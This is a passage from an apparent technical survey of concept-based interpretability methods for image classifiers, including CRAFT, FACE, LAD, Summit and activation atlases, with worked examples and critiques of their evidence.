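The table $W$ links the display of the class to the map of a single picture. For a new picture $x$ with activations $g(x)$, CRAFT keeps $W$ fixed and looks only for the amounts of each concept:

$$\min_{u\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\|g(x)-uW^{\top}\|^2$$

It then calculates how these amounts would change if the activations changed slightly. No simple formula gives $u$ under the non-negativity constraint, so Fel and colleagues use implicit differentiation. They differentiate the conditions that $u$ must satisfy, rather than tracing every step of the program that finds it.

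With the patterns (2, 1) and (1, 2) from the table above, a picture with activations of $(a_1,a_2)=(3,3)$ contains one part of each. As long as both amounts remain positive,

$$u_1=\frac{2a_1-a_2}{3},\qquad u_2=\frac{2a_2-a_1}{3}.$$

Raising the first channel by 0.3 therefore adds 0.2 to the first concept and subtracts 0.1 from the second. An ordinary attribution method can then relate the amount of each concept to the pixels. The chain saw display uses Grad-CAM, with the amount of a concept in place of the class score. One heatmap marks the blade and another marks the jeans, and crops from other images in the class show what each heatmap refers to. Like other Grad-CAM heatmaps, these rely on a linear approximation.

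CRAFT helped explain why a ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". It divided the evidence into two concepts, which Fel and colleagues call "dirt" and "ski pants". In ImageNet's shovel pictures, people often wear ski pants while clearing snow, so the astronaut's trousers could well have contributed to the label.

CRAFT described the astronaut using only concepts from shovel pictures. If none of them fits a spacesuit, it uses the closest match, even if that match is poor. A large reconstruction error would suggest a poor match, and suppressing "ski pants" in that one picture would test whether the label depended on that concept.

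### What people learned from the concepts

Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a network's answers, using a benchmark that Colin, Fel and colleagues had designed. Participants came from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each of three sessions, they studied five images with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, except those in the baseline group, who saw the predictions but no explanations.

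The benchmark has three settings. In one, participants look for a bias in a network that distinguishes huskies from wolves. Another uses leaves, which an untrained person can't classify. The last concerns the errors of a network that distinguishes kit foxes from red foxes. The table averages participants' accuracy over the three sessions.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
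|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, class concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

The husky results are the best evidence that a view of the class adds to a view of one image. People shown only the class concepts did about as well as people shown Grad-CAM, but people shown both the concepts and their heatmaps did much better.

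On leaves, CRAFT scored 86.1%, slightly above the 85.0% for SmoothGrad, an attribution method that averages over noisy copies of the image. CRAFT's score comes from 32 people who each made 21 predictions. Even if all these predictions were independent, its standard error would be about 1.3 points, so the two methods may be equally good.

On foxes, people who used CRAFT did worse than people without any explanation, and no method clearly beat the baseline. The CRAFT group had only 22 people, so it isn't certain that the explanations worsened performance, but they may have led people to look for differences in the wrong places.

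Fel and colleagues list participants only for ACE and the two versions of CRAFT, so the other figures probably come from the earlier study and from people recruited at another time, which further weakens the comparisons between groups. The group sizes for huskies (32, 22 and 22) add up to 76, but the stated total is 84.

A separate experiment tested recursion with 73 volunteers, 36 of whom worked in machine learning. They saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. For ordinary concepts, the specialists were right 70.2% of the time and the others 61.1%. For the sub-concepts found by recursion, accuracy rose to 74.8% and 67.0%, but only the non-specialists' improvement was statistically significant. When asked whether a crop fitted better with its sub-concept or the larger concept, both groups chose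 the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. This result is weaker, because a crop will usually resemble a narrow group more closely than a broad one that contains it.

### Important but not discriminative

The fox result points to a gap in CRAFT. Kit foxes and red foxes share almost all their parts, but CRAFT extracts each class's concepts separately, and neither the factorisation nor the Sobol index measures whether rival classes have the same concept.

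In an invented example, a network uses three concepts to tell chain saws from lawn mowers. The table shows how much of each concept a typical picture contains and how many points one unit of that concept adds to each class score. The lawn mower score also includes a constant of 1.

| Concept | Amount, chain saw picture | Amount, lawn mower picture | Points for "chain saw" | Points for "lawn mower" | Sobol index for "chain saw" |
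|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Vegetation | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| Saw blade | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.08 |

The chain saw picture scores 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 for "chain saw" and 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 for "lawn mower", so the network labels it correctly. The engine has by far the highest Sobol index, but removing it lowers both scores by 6 and leaves the label unchanged. Only the blade, which has the lowest index, discriminates between the two classes. Removing it lowers the chain saw score to 9 and leaves the lawn mower score at 10, so the label changes to "lawn mower".

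Two changes would reveal this. The first is to calculate the Sobol indices for the difference between the two scores, which Finer-CAM also uses for its maps. The engine and the vegetation would then have an index of 0, and the blade an index of 1. The second is to factorise the two classes' activations together and compare the amounts.

Hossain and colleagues do something close to the second. They factorise patches from two classes together and, for each concept, take the 10% of patches that contain the most of it. If at least 60% of these come from one class, they count the concept as discriminative. In the invented example, the engine would score about 50% and the blade 100%. The 60% threshold is low, because with two classes the larger share is always at least 50%. The score also reflects only what is in the pictures, so a blade that the classifier ignored would still score 100%.

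### Concepts that preserve the prediction

Factorisation can also lose the evidence that decides the label. The saw blade contributes little to the activations, so a factorisation with too few concepts might leave it out and still reconstruct $A$ fairly well. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced their activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. Accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%. Sobol indices computed from such a reconstruction describe a network that no longer behaves like the original.

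FACE adds a penalty for changing the prediction. If $p$ is the list of class probabilities from the original activations and $q$ the list from the reconstruction, FACE minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\|A-UW^{\top}\|_F^2+\lambda\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists are identical. In the chain saw example, scores of 11 and 10 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. A reconstruction without the blade gives scores of 9 and 10, which swaps the probabilities, and the divergence is 0.46. A reconstruction without the engine gives 5 and 4, the probabilities don't change, and the divergence is zero. The penalty therefore protects exactly the concept that separates the two classes. (With 1,000 classes, the engine would count as well, since it separates chain saws from robins.)

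In the ResNet-34 test, FACE kept accuracy at 100% for every class. It could also change the ranking of concepts, as with rabbits, where CRAFT ranked the head first and FACE ranked the fur first. But the penalty applies to all the concepts together, so it ensures that they jointly carry enough information for the prediction but does not ensure that any one of them corresponds to something a person would recognise.

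To compare rankings like these, Bhusal and colleagues use two tests:

- **Concept deletion** removes concepts from the activations, starting with the most important, and records the network's accuracy after each removal. The result is the area above the accuracy curve, so a higher number means that the top concepts were more necessary.
- **Concept insertion** starts from blank activations and adds the concepts back in the same order. A higher number means that fewer concepts were sufficient to restore the right label.

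For the chain saw picture, the Sobol ranking removes the engine, then the vegetation, then the blade. The label stays correct until the blade is removed, so the accuracies are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the area above the curve is 0.17. Removing the blade first gives accuracies of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and an area of 0.83. The insertion scores for the two rankings are also 0.17 and 0.83.

Fel and colleagues measured the class score instead of accuracy in their version of these tests. This reverses the result, because removing the engine lowers the chain saw score by 6, while removing the blade lowers it by only 2. Tests based on accuracy are therefore better at showing whether a concept discriminates between classes.

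### Does a fitting name prove use?

In all these methods, a person names the concepts afterwards. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) introduces Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which starts with the names instead. Given the name of a class, a language model proposes 25 short descriptions of things that might be visible, such as "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" for an electric guitar. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, then estimates where each thing is. For each point of a grid on the image, LAD makes a copy with a small red circle at that point, and CLIP compares every copy with a phrase such as "a photo of maple neck".

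This gives a table $S$ with the strength of each named concept at each position. LAD then reverses the usual procedure. It keeps $S$ fixed in place of $U$ and learns only the channels that go with each name:

$$\min_{W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\|\bar A-SW^{\top}\|_F^2$$

Here $\bar A$ has one row for each position in each image, rather than one for each crop. For a new image, LAD finds the amounts from the network's activations and the learned $W$, as CRAFT does, and no longer needs CLIP.

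Akash and colleagues compared the four methods on 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34. Higher is better in every column. "Accuracy kept" is how often the reconstructed activations give the same label as the original ones.

| Method | Accuracy kept | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 99.7% | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| CRAFT | 97.6% | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| FACE | 99.8% | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| LAD | 100% | 0.973 | 0.902 |

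LAD's concepts restore the correct label fastest, while FACE's concepts are the most necessary for that label. The same was true of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes. LAD can therefore name its concepts while performing only slightly worse on these tests.

Akash and colleagues also replaced the fixed table $S$ with a learned one, as in ordinary factorisation. The deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507, and they conclude that the language determines which concepts the method finds. The experiment shows that the fixed maps matter, but not that the names are right, because it removed both together. Swapping the names between maps would not change the scores, since the calculation uses only the maps. A better control would use maps for irrelevant phrases, such as the parts of a guitar for pictures of bananas. If those maps also scored about 0.9, the choice of names would explain little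 of the original score.

A concept's name can fit its heatmap and pass the deletion test even when the network uses something else. Suppose that in a collection of horse pictures, a photographer's tag always lies on grass, and every patch of grass has a tag. One channel responds to grass and another to the tag. The map for "grassy field" matches both channels perfectly, so LAD gives the concept equal strength on both. If the horse score is five times the tag channel, deleting "grassy field" lowers the score from 5 to 0 and the heatmap covers grass, even though the score doesn't depend on the grass channel.

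LAD's vocabulary is weakest for spurious features that nobody expected, because a language model given only the word "horse" is unlikely to propose "photographer's tag". Group methods have been most useful for finding such features. The number that LAD prints beside each name doesn't help find them either, because it is the concept's share of the reconstruction, and a feature with strong activations can have a large share without affecting the label.

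In two of Akash and colleagues' own experiments, the named concepts did not match the evidence the network used. On photographs of skin lesions, LAD's deletion score was only 0.418, though still higher than CRAFT's 0.366 and FACE's 0.254. Most of the named concepts lay on the edge of the lesion or the skin around it. "Fluid filled", for example, formed a ring around a vascular lesion. Removing these concepts left most of the network's evidence in place.

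The other experiment used a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and collects the information for its decision in a separate "class token". The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the map for "cold blooded" marked the rock and water around a crocodile. The insertion score was 0.98 and the deletion score 0.02. Akash and colleagues had left the class token untouched, so the network could still get much of the answer from it after the concepts were removed. For the same reason, the high insertion score doesn't show that the network used the ears. Editing the ears out of the photograph and running the whole network again would be a fairer test.

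## Maps and graphs that summarise many classes at once

CRAFT did not help people tell kit foxes from red foxes, perhaps because it extracts the concepts of each class separately. A display of many classes can show directly whether a feature belongs to one class, to a family of related classes or to almost every class. Blocks, Summit and the activation atlas are displays of this kind, and all three mainly describe GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), a network that sorts ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes.

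### Classes ordered by confusion

In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) used a confusion matrix to study the mistakes that networks make. The matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the pictures of the row's class that the network assigned to the column's class. When the researchers put similar classes next to each other, more than 98% of the mistakes fell into two blocks along the diagonal, one for natural objects such as plants and animals and the other for artefacts such as vehicles and devices. If the blocks were equal in size and the mistakes were random, the figure would be about 50%.

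Each block contains smaller ones, such as a block of birds. The same grouping appears in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, although the networks did not use this hierarchy in training.

Their system, Blocks, keeps this order to show what happens inside the network. In its response map, each row is a class, each column is a neuron (here, a kernel with its channel), and the colour gives the neuron's average activation over the pictures of the class. A neuron that responds to birds in general appears as a bright band across the bird rows. To find such neurons for a group of classes, Blocks ranks every neuron by the ratio

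$$\frac{q_{\text{in}}}{q_{\text{out}}}.$$

The neuron's total response is above $q_{\text{in}}$ for three quarters of the group's pictures and below $q_{\text{out}}$ for three quarters of all other pictures. If $q_{\text{in}}$ is 6 and $q_{\text{out}}$ is 2, for example, their ratio is 3.

The ratio accounts for the other classes, but a neuron can respond strongly to a fifth of the pictures outside the group and still rank near the top. Alsallakh and colleagues noticed that some neurons for wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, and they attribute this to a pose the two groups share.

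No neuron in an early layer responded specifically to wheeled vehicles, but some in a later layer did. Shape and pose distinguished birds, mammals and insects, while the background helped to distinguish fishes and geological formations. No neuron responded very differently to devices than to everything else. The researchers attribute this to devices varying too much to share features, which is plausible because "device" describes a function rather than an appearance. But the ratio measures one neuron at a time, so several neurons together might still separate devices from everything else.

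Blocks also links features to errors. At an intermediate layer, the four most relevant neurons for "strawberry" responded to red objects, dotted objects, bumpy objects, and triangular natural objects. Unripe strawberries and greyscale pictures of strawberries did not activate the neuron for red objects, and the network often mislabelled them.

To see how much colour matters elsewhere, Alsallakh and colleagues converted the whole validation set to greyscale. Precision, the share of pictures assigned to a group that belong to it, fell by 60 percentage points for fruits, 43 for vegetables and 67 for dishes. Some loss was likely anyway, because the network had learned from colour pictures, but the food groups lost the most, which fits the strawberry result.

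They then used the hierarchy to improve AlexNet. During training, they attached branches to its convolutional layers and trained each branch to sort pictures into broad groups, starting with three groups at the first layer. They removed the branches after training. The top-5 error, which is the share of pictures whose true label isn't among the network's five highest-scoring labels, fell from 19.6% to 13.0%.

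Alsallakh and colleagues credit the hierarchy with the entire gain. However, the extra branches also give the early layers their own training signal, which might help however the classes are grouped. Training with random groups would show how much the hierarchy itself contributes.

### One graph per class

The response map treats each layer separately, so it doesn't show how the features of one layer feed into the next. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Summit*, add these connections. Their system summarises each class as a graph in five steps:

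1. Run the 1.2 million ImageNet images through GoogLeNet. At each of nine layers, record the highest activation in every channel, which indicates how strongly its feature appears anywhere in the picture.
2. Keep the strongest channels of each picture. Convert a layer's values to shares of their total and, starting with the largest, keep channels as long as the shares add up to no more than 3%. If the largest shares are 1.2%, 0.9%, 0.7% and 0.5%, the picture keeps three channels, because the fourth would bring the total to 3.3%. For each class, count the pictures that kept each channel.
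3. Measure the influence of each channel on the channels of the next layer. For each channel in the next layer, keep the five most influential inputs, and again count over the pictures of the class.
4. Join the channels into a graph, with the counts from step 3 as the strengths of the connections. Score every channel with personalised PageRank, an algorithm related to the one that Google developed for ranking web pages.
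5. In each layer, keep the highest-scoring channels until they account for 7.5% of the layer's total score.

Step 3 is possible because a convolution is a sum with one part for each input channel. If $X_i$ is channel $i$ of the earlier layer and $K_i^{(j)}$ is the slice of kernel $j$ that reads it, then channel $j$ of the next layer is, before the non-linear function,

$$Y_j=\sum_i X_i * K_i^{(j)},$$

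where $*$ is the sliding multiplication. The highest value in the grid $X_i*K_i^{(j)}$ is the influence of $i$ on $j$. A channel that mainly suppresses another will rarely have a high maximum, so the graph tends to omit evidence against a feature.

PageRank combines the two sets of counts. If $p_j$ is channel $j$'s normalised count from step 2 and $w_{ij}$ is the count for the connection from $i$ to $j$, the score $r_j$ satisfies

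$$r_j=(1-d)\,p_j+d\sum_i r_i\,\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{ik}},$$

where $d$ is a constant, usually 0.85. A channel therefore scores highly if it is often among the strongest in the class, or if other high-scoring channels feed strongly into it.

Hohman and colleagues call the result an attribution graph. The name is somewhat misleading, because none of these steps uses the class score. Principal Feature Visualisation doesn't use it either. The researchers suggest starting from LRP relevance instead of activations, which would bring in the class score.

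Five channels had high activations whatever the picture showed, so a method that ignored the score made them look important in many classes. One responded to the frame of the image. Like water in the invented bird collection, these channels were common but not discriminative. Hohman and colleagues excluded them and generated all the graphs again.

### What the class graphs revealed

Most of the pictures of "tench", a yellow-brown fish, showed a person holding the catch, and the graph for this class contained many channels for fingers, hands and people. The first fish and scale detectors appeared in a middle layer, and none of them responded to a fish's eyes, face or fins.

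Hohman and colleagues then looked at the lionfish, which people rarely hold because of its venomous spines. Its graph had no people detectors and few detectors for parts of fish, but many for stripes and quills. This comparison shows that the hand channels don't fire for every fish.

The researchers conclude that the network uses people to recognise tench. The graph alone can't establish this, because hands are so common in the tench pictures. Covering the hands and recording the tench score would test their conclusion.

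The researchers compared the graphs for "black bear" and "brown bear". The classes shared many channels in the middle layers. Towards the output, separate channels appeared for black and brown fur and for the faces of the two bears, while others represented bears in general. The network therefore seems to distinguish the bears by colour, as a person might.

Intersecting two graphs is a simple way to find features that may discriminate between classes, but the result depends on the cut-off. A channel that barely makes one bear's graph and narrowly misses the other's would look exclusive to the first bear. Comparing the counts would avoid this.

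A class's neighbours can also change from layer to layer. In the early layers, "horsecart" had counts similar to those of machines such as harvesters and snowploughs. In the middle layers it was closer to bison and oxen, and at the last convolutional layer it was again closer to the machines. A graph of "horsecart" alone would show both wheels and horses, but only comparing it with other classes shows which dominates at each stage.

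### An atlas of activations

Summit displays individual channels, although networks mostly use them in combination. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) starts from the combinations that occur in real pictures.

The researchers passed one million randomly chosen ImageNet pictures through GoogLeNet. For each picture, they recorded the activations at one random position in one layer. Each record is a list of numbers, one per channel. A program called UMAP placed the records on a flat map, with similar records close together. They drew a grid over the map and averaged the records in each cell.

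Feature visualisation turns each average into a picture. The program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels so that the network's activations $h$ come to resemble the average $v$. The quantity to maximise is

$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^n},$$

which is the dot product of the two lists multiplied by the $n$th power of the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine keeps strong activations of the wrong kind from winning. Suppose $v$ is (3, 4), one picture produces activations of (10, 0) and another produces (3, 4). The dot products are 30 and 25, so the dot product alone would favour the picture that lacks the second feature altogether. The cosines are 0.6 and 1, so with $n=1$ the values become 18 and 25, and the better match wins.

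The researchers also label each cell with the class whose score it raises most. They estimate a cell's effect on a class score by multiplying each activation by the gradient of that score and averaging the results over the cell. This estimate is reliable at the last layer before the class scores, where the scores depend linearly on the activations, but at earlier layers it is a linear approximation, as in Grad-CAM.

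In an atlas of a middle layer, animal heads lie in one corner, followed by fur, legs, bare ground, beaches and water. The water cells support "starfish" and "sea lion" as well as "seashore". The network apparently uses much the same activations for all three classes, so water alone can't separate them, and displays built from a single class cannot reveal this overlap.

The atlas shows a similar overlap for "fireboat". In one of the later middle layers, windows, cranes and water all support "fireboat", but windows support "streetcar" even more strongly. Water is the better clue for telling the two classes apart.

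In an announcement for Google, Carter (2019) says the atlas reveals a "machine-learned alphabet for images". Words might be a better comparison, since each cell combines many channels. The paper acknowledges that the atlas loses the structure behind these combinations, so it doesn't show which new combinations are possible.

The map also depends on how it is drawn. UMAP and t-SNE can give different layouts, and averaging over large cells can hide a feature. A cell's average may also be a combination that occurs in no photograph, as with the averaged sail and wheelhouse channels. The researchers tried several clustering methods instead of a grid but found the pictures harder to interpret. They also cannot align the maps of different layers or networks, because similar features end up in unrelated places.

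### Baseballs and sharks

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues keep the activations that contribute most to the classes' scores. They arrange the pictures horizontally by the difference between the two contributions, so features that favour one class lie on the left and those that favour the other lie on the right. Finer-CAM uses the same kind of difference for a single image.

In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side resembled the red stitching on a baseball. In the last layer, the corresponding cell supported many kinds of ball, most strongly "baseball". The researchers suspected that one detector responded both to red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed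 to "baseball".

This is the clearest example of what a view of many classes adds. Whale and shark photographs seldom contain baseballs, so clustering or factorising them would probably have produced an unremarkable group of shark mouths. The label from a third class showed what else could activate the detector.

Two other pairs of classes gave similar results. Between "snorkel" and "scuba diver", a round, shiny metal object favoured "scuba diver" but strongly supported "steam locomotive", perhaps because the network uses the same detector for such objects and air tanks. Between "frying pan" and "wok", noodles favoured "wok". Pasting noodles beside a frying pan lowered the "frying pan" score less than the other edits had lowered the scores of their original classes. The map had suggested this smaller effect, because noodles lay closer to its middle.

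A single edit could succeed by chance, so Carter and colleagues tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class. The network classified about two in five of the patched images as the intended class. This rose to about half when the researchers chose the best patch corner and size for each image. They also compared each patch with random noise to check that it wasn't just covering evidence for the original class.

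The tests support a causal link between the pasted objects and the labels. They don't show how common these confusions are, because the researchers chose the comparisons and acknowledge that not every comparison reveals such a patch. Choosing the best position for every image also gives the patch several chances to succeed. Pasting in an unrelated object, such as a teapot, would be a stricter control than noise, since any recognisable object might disrupt the network.

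### How reliable are synthesised images?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, object more generally that a network may process synthesised images quite differently from photographs. If so, a picture that strongly activates a feature may not resemble what activates it in practice.

They first showed that someone with access to a network can make the pictures show anything. In one example, a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its synthesised image shows a doughnut. Let $F$ be the activation of a feather unit and $D$ that of a doughnut unit. An added classifier, $E$, outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image. With a large constant $k$, the deceptive unit computes

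$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big).$$

For a photograph, $E=1$, so the doughnut term is zero and only $F$ remains. During image synthesis, $E=0$, so the feather term is zero and the program can raise the remaining term, $D$, only by drawing a doughnut. When the researchers did this for every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different technique, they made the synthesised images for all 512 units in a ResNet-50 layer nearly identical, with no loss of accuracy.

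Ordinary networks contain no such circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered GoogLeNet. They synthesised an image for each class and compared its activations with those of photographs, layer by layer. They scaled similarity so that photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthesised images stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where the activations for a synthesised cat were about as unlike those for a photographed cat as the activations for a photographed pizza were. Similarity rose only in the last third.

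Finally, they proved that the images can't guarantee an understanding of a unit without strong assumptions about the network. Two units can have the same most activating image even though one responds strongly to nearly every photograph and the other to almost none. Knowing that image isn't even enough to reliably predict whether a new photograph will bring the unit closer to its maximum or its minimum. The images could still be informative in many actual networks, even without a guarantee.

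This objection applies mainly to the pictures in the atlas's cells, because the layout and class labels come from activations of real photographs. The layer-by-layer test also used images for single units in the last layer, whereas the atlas visualises averages over many channels. A similar test of the atlas would pass each cell's picture back through the network and compare its activations in earlier layers with those of the photographs behind the cell. The baseball finding is better supported because the synthesised image only suggested what to paste, and the test itself used real pictures.

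Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always showing them with real examples. When the user points at a channel, Summit shows ten patches from the pictures in the whole dataset that activate it most. These help when the synthesised image is hard to read, but they show only the channel's strongest responses and may come from classes other than the one the user is studying. For the detector of teeth and stitching, all ten could be baseballs, which would puzzle a user looking at the graph of a shark. Showing patches from the class itself, including some with moderate activations, would make the display more useful. Someone can still manipulate a network to change which real examples appear, so they are not a complete safeguard.

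### Concepts traced from layer to layer

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) presents a framework that illustrates its concepts entirely with real images. The framework pairs the activations at each position of a layer with a map of the pixels that produced them. This map is called an instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF).

The map builds up layer by layer. If $v_j$ is the list of activations at position $j$ and $\hat v_i$ is the part of it that came from position $i$ in the previous layer, the share of $i$ is

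$$\mu_i=\frac{\hat v_i\cdot v_j}{\|v_j\|^2}.$$

For example, if $v_j$ is (3, 4) and its two parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4), the shares are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64. The pixel map for $j$ is then the sum of the two earlier maps, weighted by these shares. LRP also divides results among their inputs, but it treats each channel separately instead of keeping all the channels at a position together, as this method does.

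To find concepts, Kim and colleagues collect 50,000 lists of activations per layer, one from each image. They choose positions with probability in proportion to how much each position contributes to the class scores, because random positions, as in the atlas, would include a lot of sky and grass. A version of *k*-means then divides the lists into clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes a concept. All classes use the same set of concepts, so the graph can show which concepts several classes share.

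The connections between concepts come from integrated gradients, a method that increases the activations from zero to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way. Averaging helps when an effect levels off. Suppose a later concept's strength equals that of an earlier one up to a limit of 1, and the earlier concept has a strength of 4. The gradient at 4 is zero, which suggests that the earlier concept has no effect. Along the path from 0 to 4, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter and zero afterwards, so the average is 0.25. Multiplying this average by the earlier concept's strength of 4 gives the correct contribution of 1.

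In a ResNet-50, the graph for "house finch" includes a concept for red in a lower layer, which contributes to "bird chest" in a higher layer. According to the graph, the classification depends heavily on red, even though little of the picture is red and most of it is grey background. The graph thus separates general bird features that similar-looking classes share, such as "round head" and "bird torso", from the red plumage that distinguishes the house finch.

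The researchers also traced an adversarial image, a border collie altered so that the network labelled it "sea slug". In the graph, a strong concept for black and white stripes, normally associated with the dog's fur, combines with a weak one for a sea slug's wrinkles. The kernel groups of Shi and colleagues showed which features an altered image had lost. This graph also shows what evidence the wrong class gained, though a single example doesn't show how often such attacks work this way.

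### Testing the connections

Kim and colleagues tested the connections on 100 ImageNet images. They removed concepts from one layer in order of their estimated influence on a concept in the next, and measured how quickly the activations moved away from the later concept. They also added concepts back in the same order. Integrated gradients identified the influential concepts better than the other attribution methods. This supports the choice of method, but the test didn't measure the effect on the class score.

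The test is also run on a reconstruction of the network's activations, which loses much of the original information. In eight layers of the ResNet-50, the relative error of the clustered concepts ranged from 0.37 to 0.69, where 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is the error from replacing everything with zeros. At 0.69, nearly half of the squared size of the activations is missing. FACE showed that such losses can change the predicted label, so it would be useful to know how often the network still gives the right answer from these reconstructions.

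In separate tests, the researchers evaluated the pixel maps on 752 images with outlined objects. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, and higher is better in every column. The first column is the share of images where the map's highest point lies on the object. The second is the share of positive relevance that falls on the object. The third is the correlation between the relevance of randomly chosen pixels and the drop in the class score when the researchers set those pixels to zero.

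| Map | Highest point on object | Relevance on object | Correlation with score drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.946 | 0.424 | 0.128 |
| Kim and colleagues, 28 × 28 | 0.952 | 0.579 | 0.142 |
| Kim and colleagues, full resolution | 0.953 | 0.576 | 0.082 |

The new maps stay on the object much better. This isn't always desirable, because if a network relies on a photographer's tag, a correct map should highlight the tag. The last column is closer to a test of what the network uses. The new maps improve only slightly on Grad-CAM in that column at the coarser resolution, and the sharpest maps do worse.

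Kim and colleagues present the graphs as plausible explanations and don't claim to identify causes. The role of red in recognising the house finch would be easy to test by recolouring the plumage in the photographs without changing its shape or texture. If the graph is right, this should lower the house finch's score more than the scores of the birds that share its head and torso features.

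## Sparse autoencoder features and the classes they respond to

Many channels respond to several unrelated things, as the GoogLeNet detector seemed to do with shark mouths and baseball stitching. Researchers call these channels polysemantic. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has channels, so features have to share channels.

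Suppose a layer has two channels. A gull gives the activations (5, 0), a propeller gives (0, 5) and a checked tablecloth gives (3, 4). Channel 1 responds to both gulls and tablecloths, so the pictures that activate it would look incoherent as a group. But the three activation vectors point in different directions, so the two channels together show which object is present.

A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions. It is a small extra network that trains on the activations of the original network, which stays unchanged. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, set out the standard version. An encoder turns the activations $x$ into a longer list $z$ of feature strengths, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

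$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the columns together make up the dictionary. Training minimises

$$L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i .$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero.

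For the layer with two channels, a dictionary of three features could have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with this encoder:

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_1-\tfrac34x_2\big),\quad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_2-\tfrac43x_1\big),\quad z_3=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac52x_1+\tfrac52x_2-\tfrac{25}{2}\big)$$

The encoder maps the tablecloth's activations to $z=(0,0,5)$, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Feature values of 3 for gull and 4 for propeller would also reconstruct (3, 4) exactly, but with $\lambda=0.01$ the penalty would be 0.07 instead of 0.05, so training favours the single feature. The scheme depends on few features being present at once. A picture with a gull and a propeller gives (5, 5), which this encoder wrongly encodes as a very strong tablecloth with a little gull.

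Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit, such as a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the $k$ strongest features and sets the rest to zero. With either method, the dictionary usually covers all the classes in a collection, so the same feature can appear in several classes. CRAFT's 25 concepts, by contrast, are for a single class.

### Grids of images and class selectivity

Because the features have no names, the usual way to interpret one is to rank all the images, or patches of images, by how strongly they activate it and show the top few dozen in a grid. If the grid shows 50 gulls, the obvious reading is that the feature detects gulls.

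A class selectivity index makes this reading more precise. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), which introduced a version of it for the units of a network, borrowed the idea from neuroscience. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the average activation for the class with the highest average and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average over all other classes, the index is

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}} .$$

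The class selectivity index is 0 for a feature that responds equally to every class and 1 for a feature that responds to only one. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero when a unit never responds.

A grid can make a feature look much more selective than its index does. Suppose a feature has an average activation of 5 for one airliner and 4.5 for another, and the 50 strongest patches all come from the first. The grid then shows only one class, but the index is 0.5/9.5, or about 0.05. A class with more images also has more chances to fill the grid. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) calculates its index from the labels of the top images, weighted by activation, so the result is closer to what a person sees in a grid, but it has the same weakness.

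### Gulls and white throats

Chatzoudis and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder on CLIP's activations for CUB-200, a dataset of bird species. They describe two of its features in detail. The top images for feature 511 show gulls with grey upper parts and white underparts. Those for feature 3067 show birds with a white throat and black eyes, from more varied species. They also counted how often each feature was active in each species.

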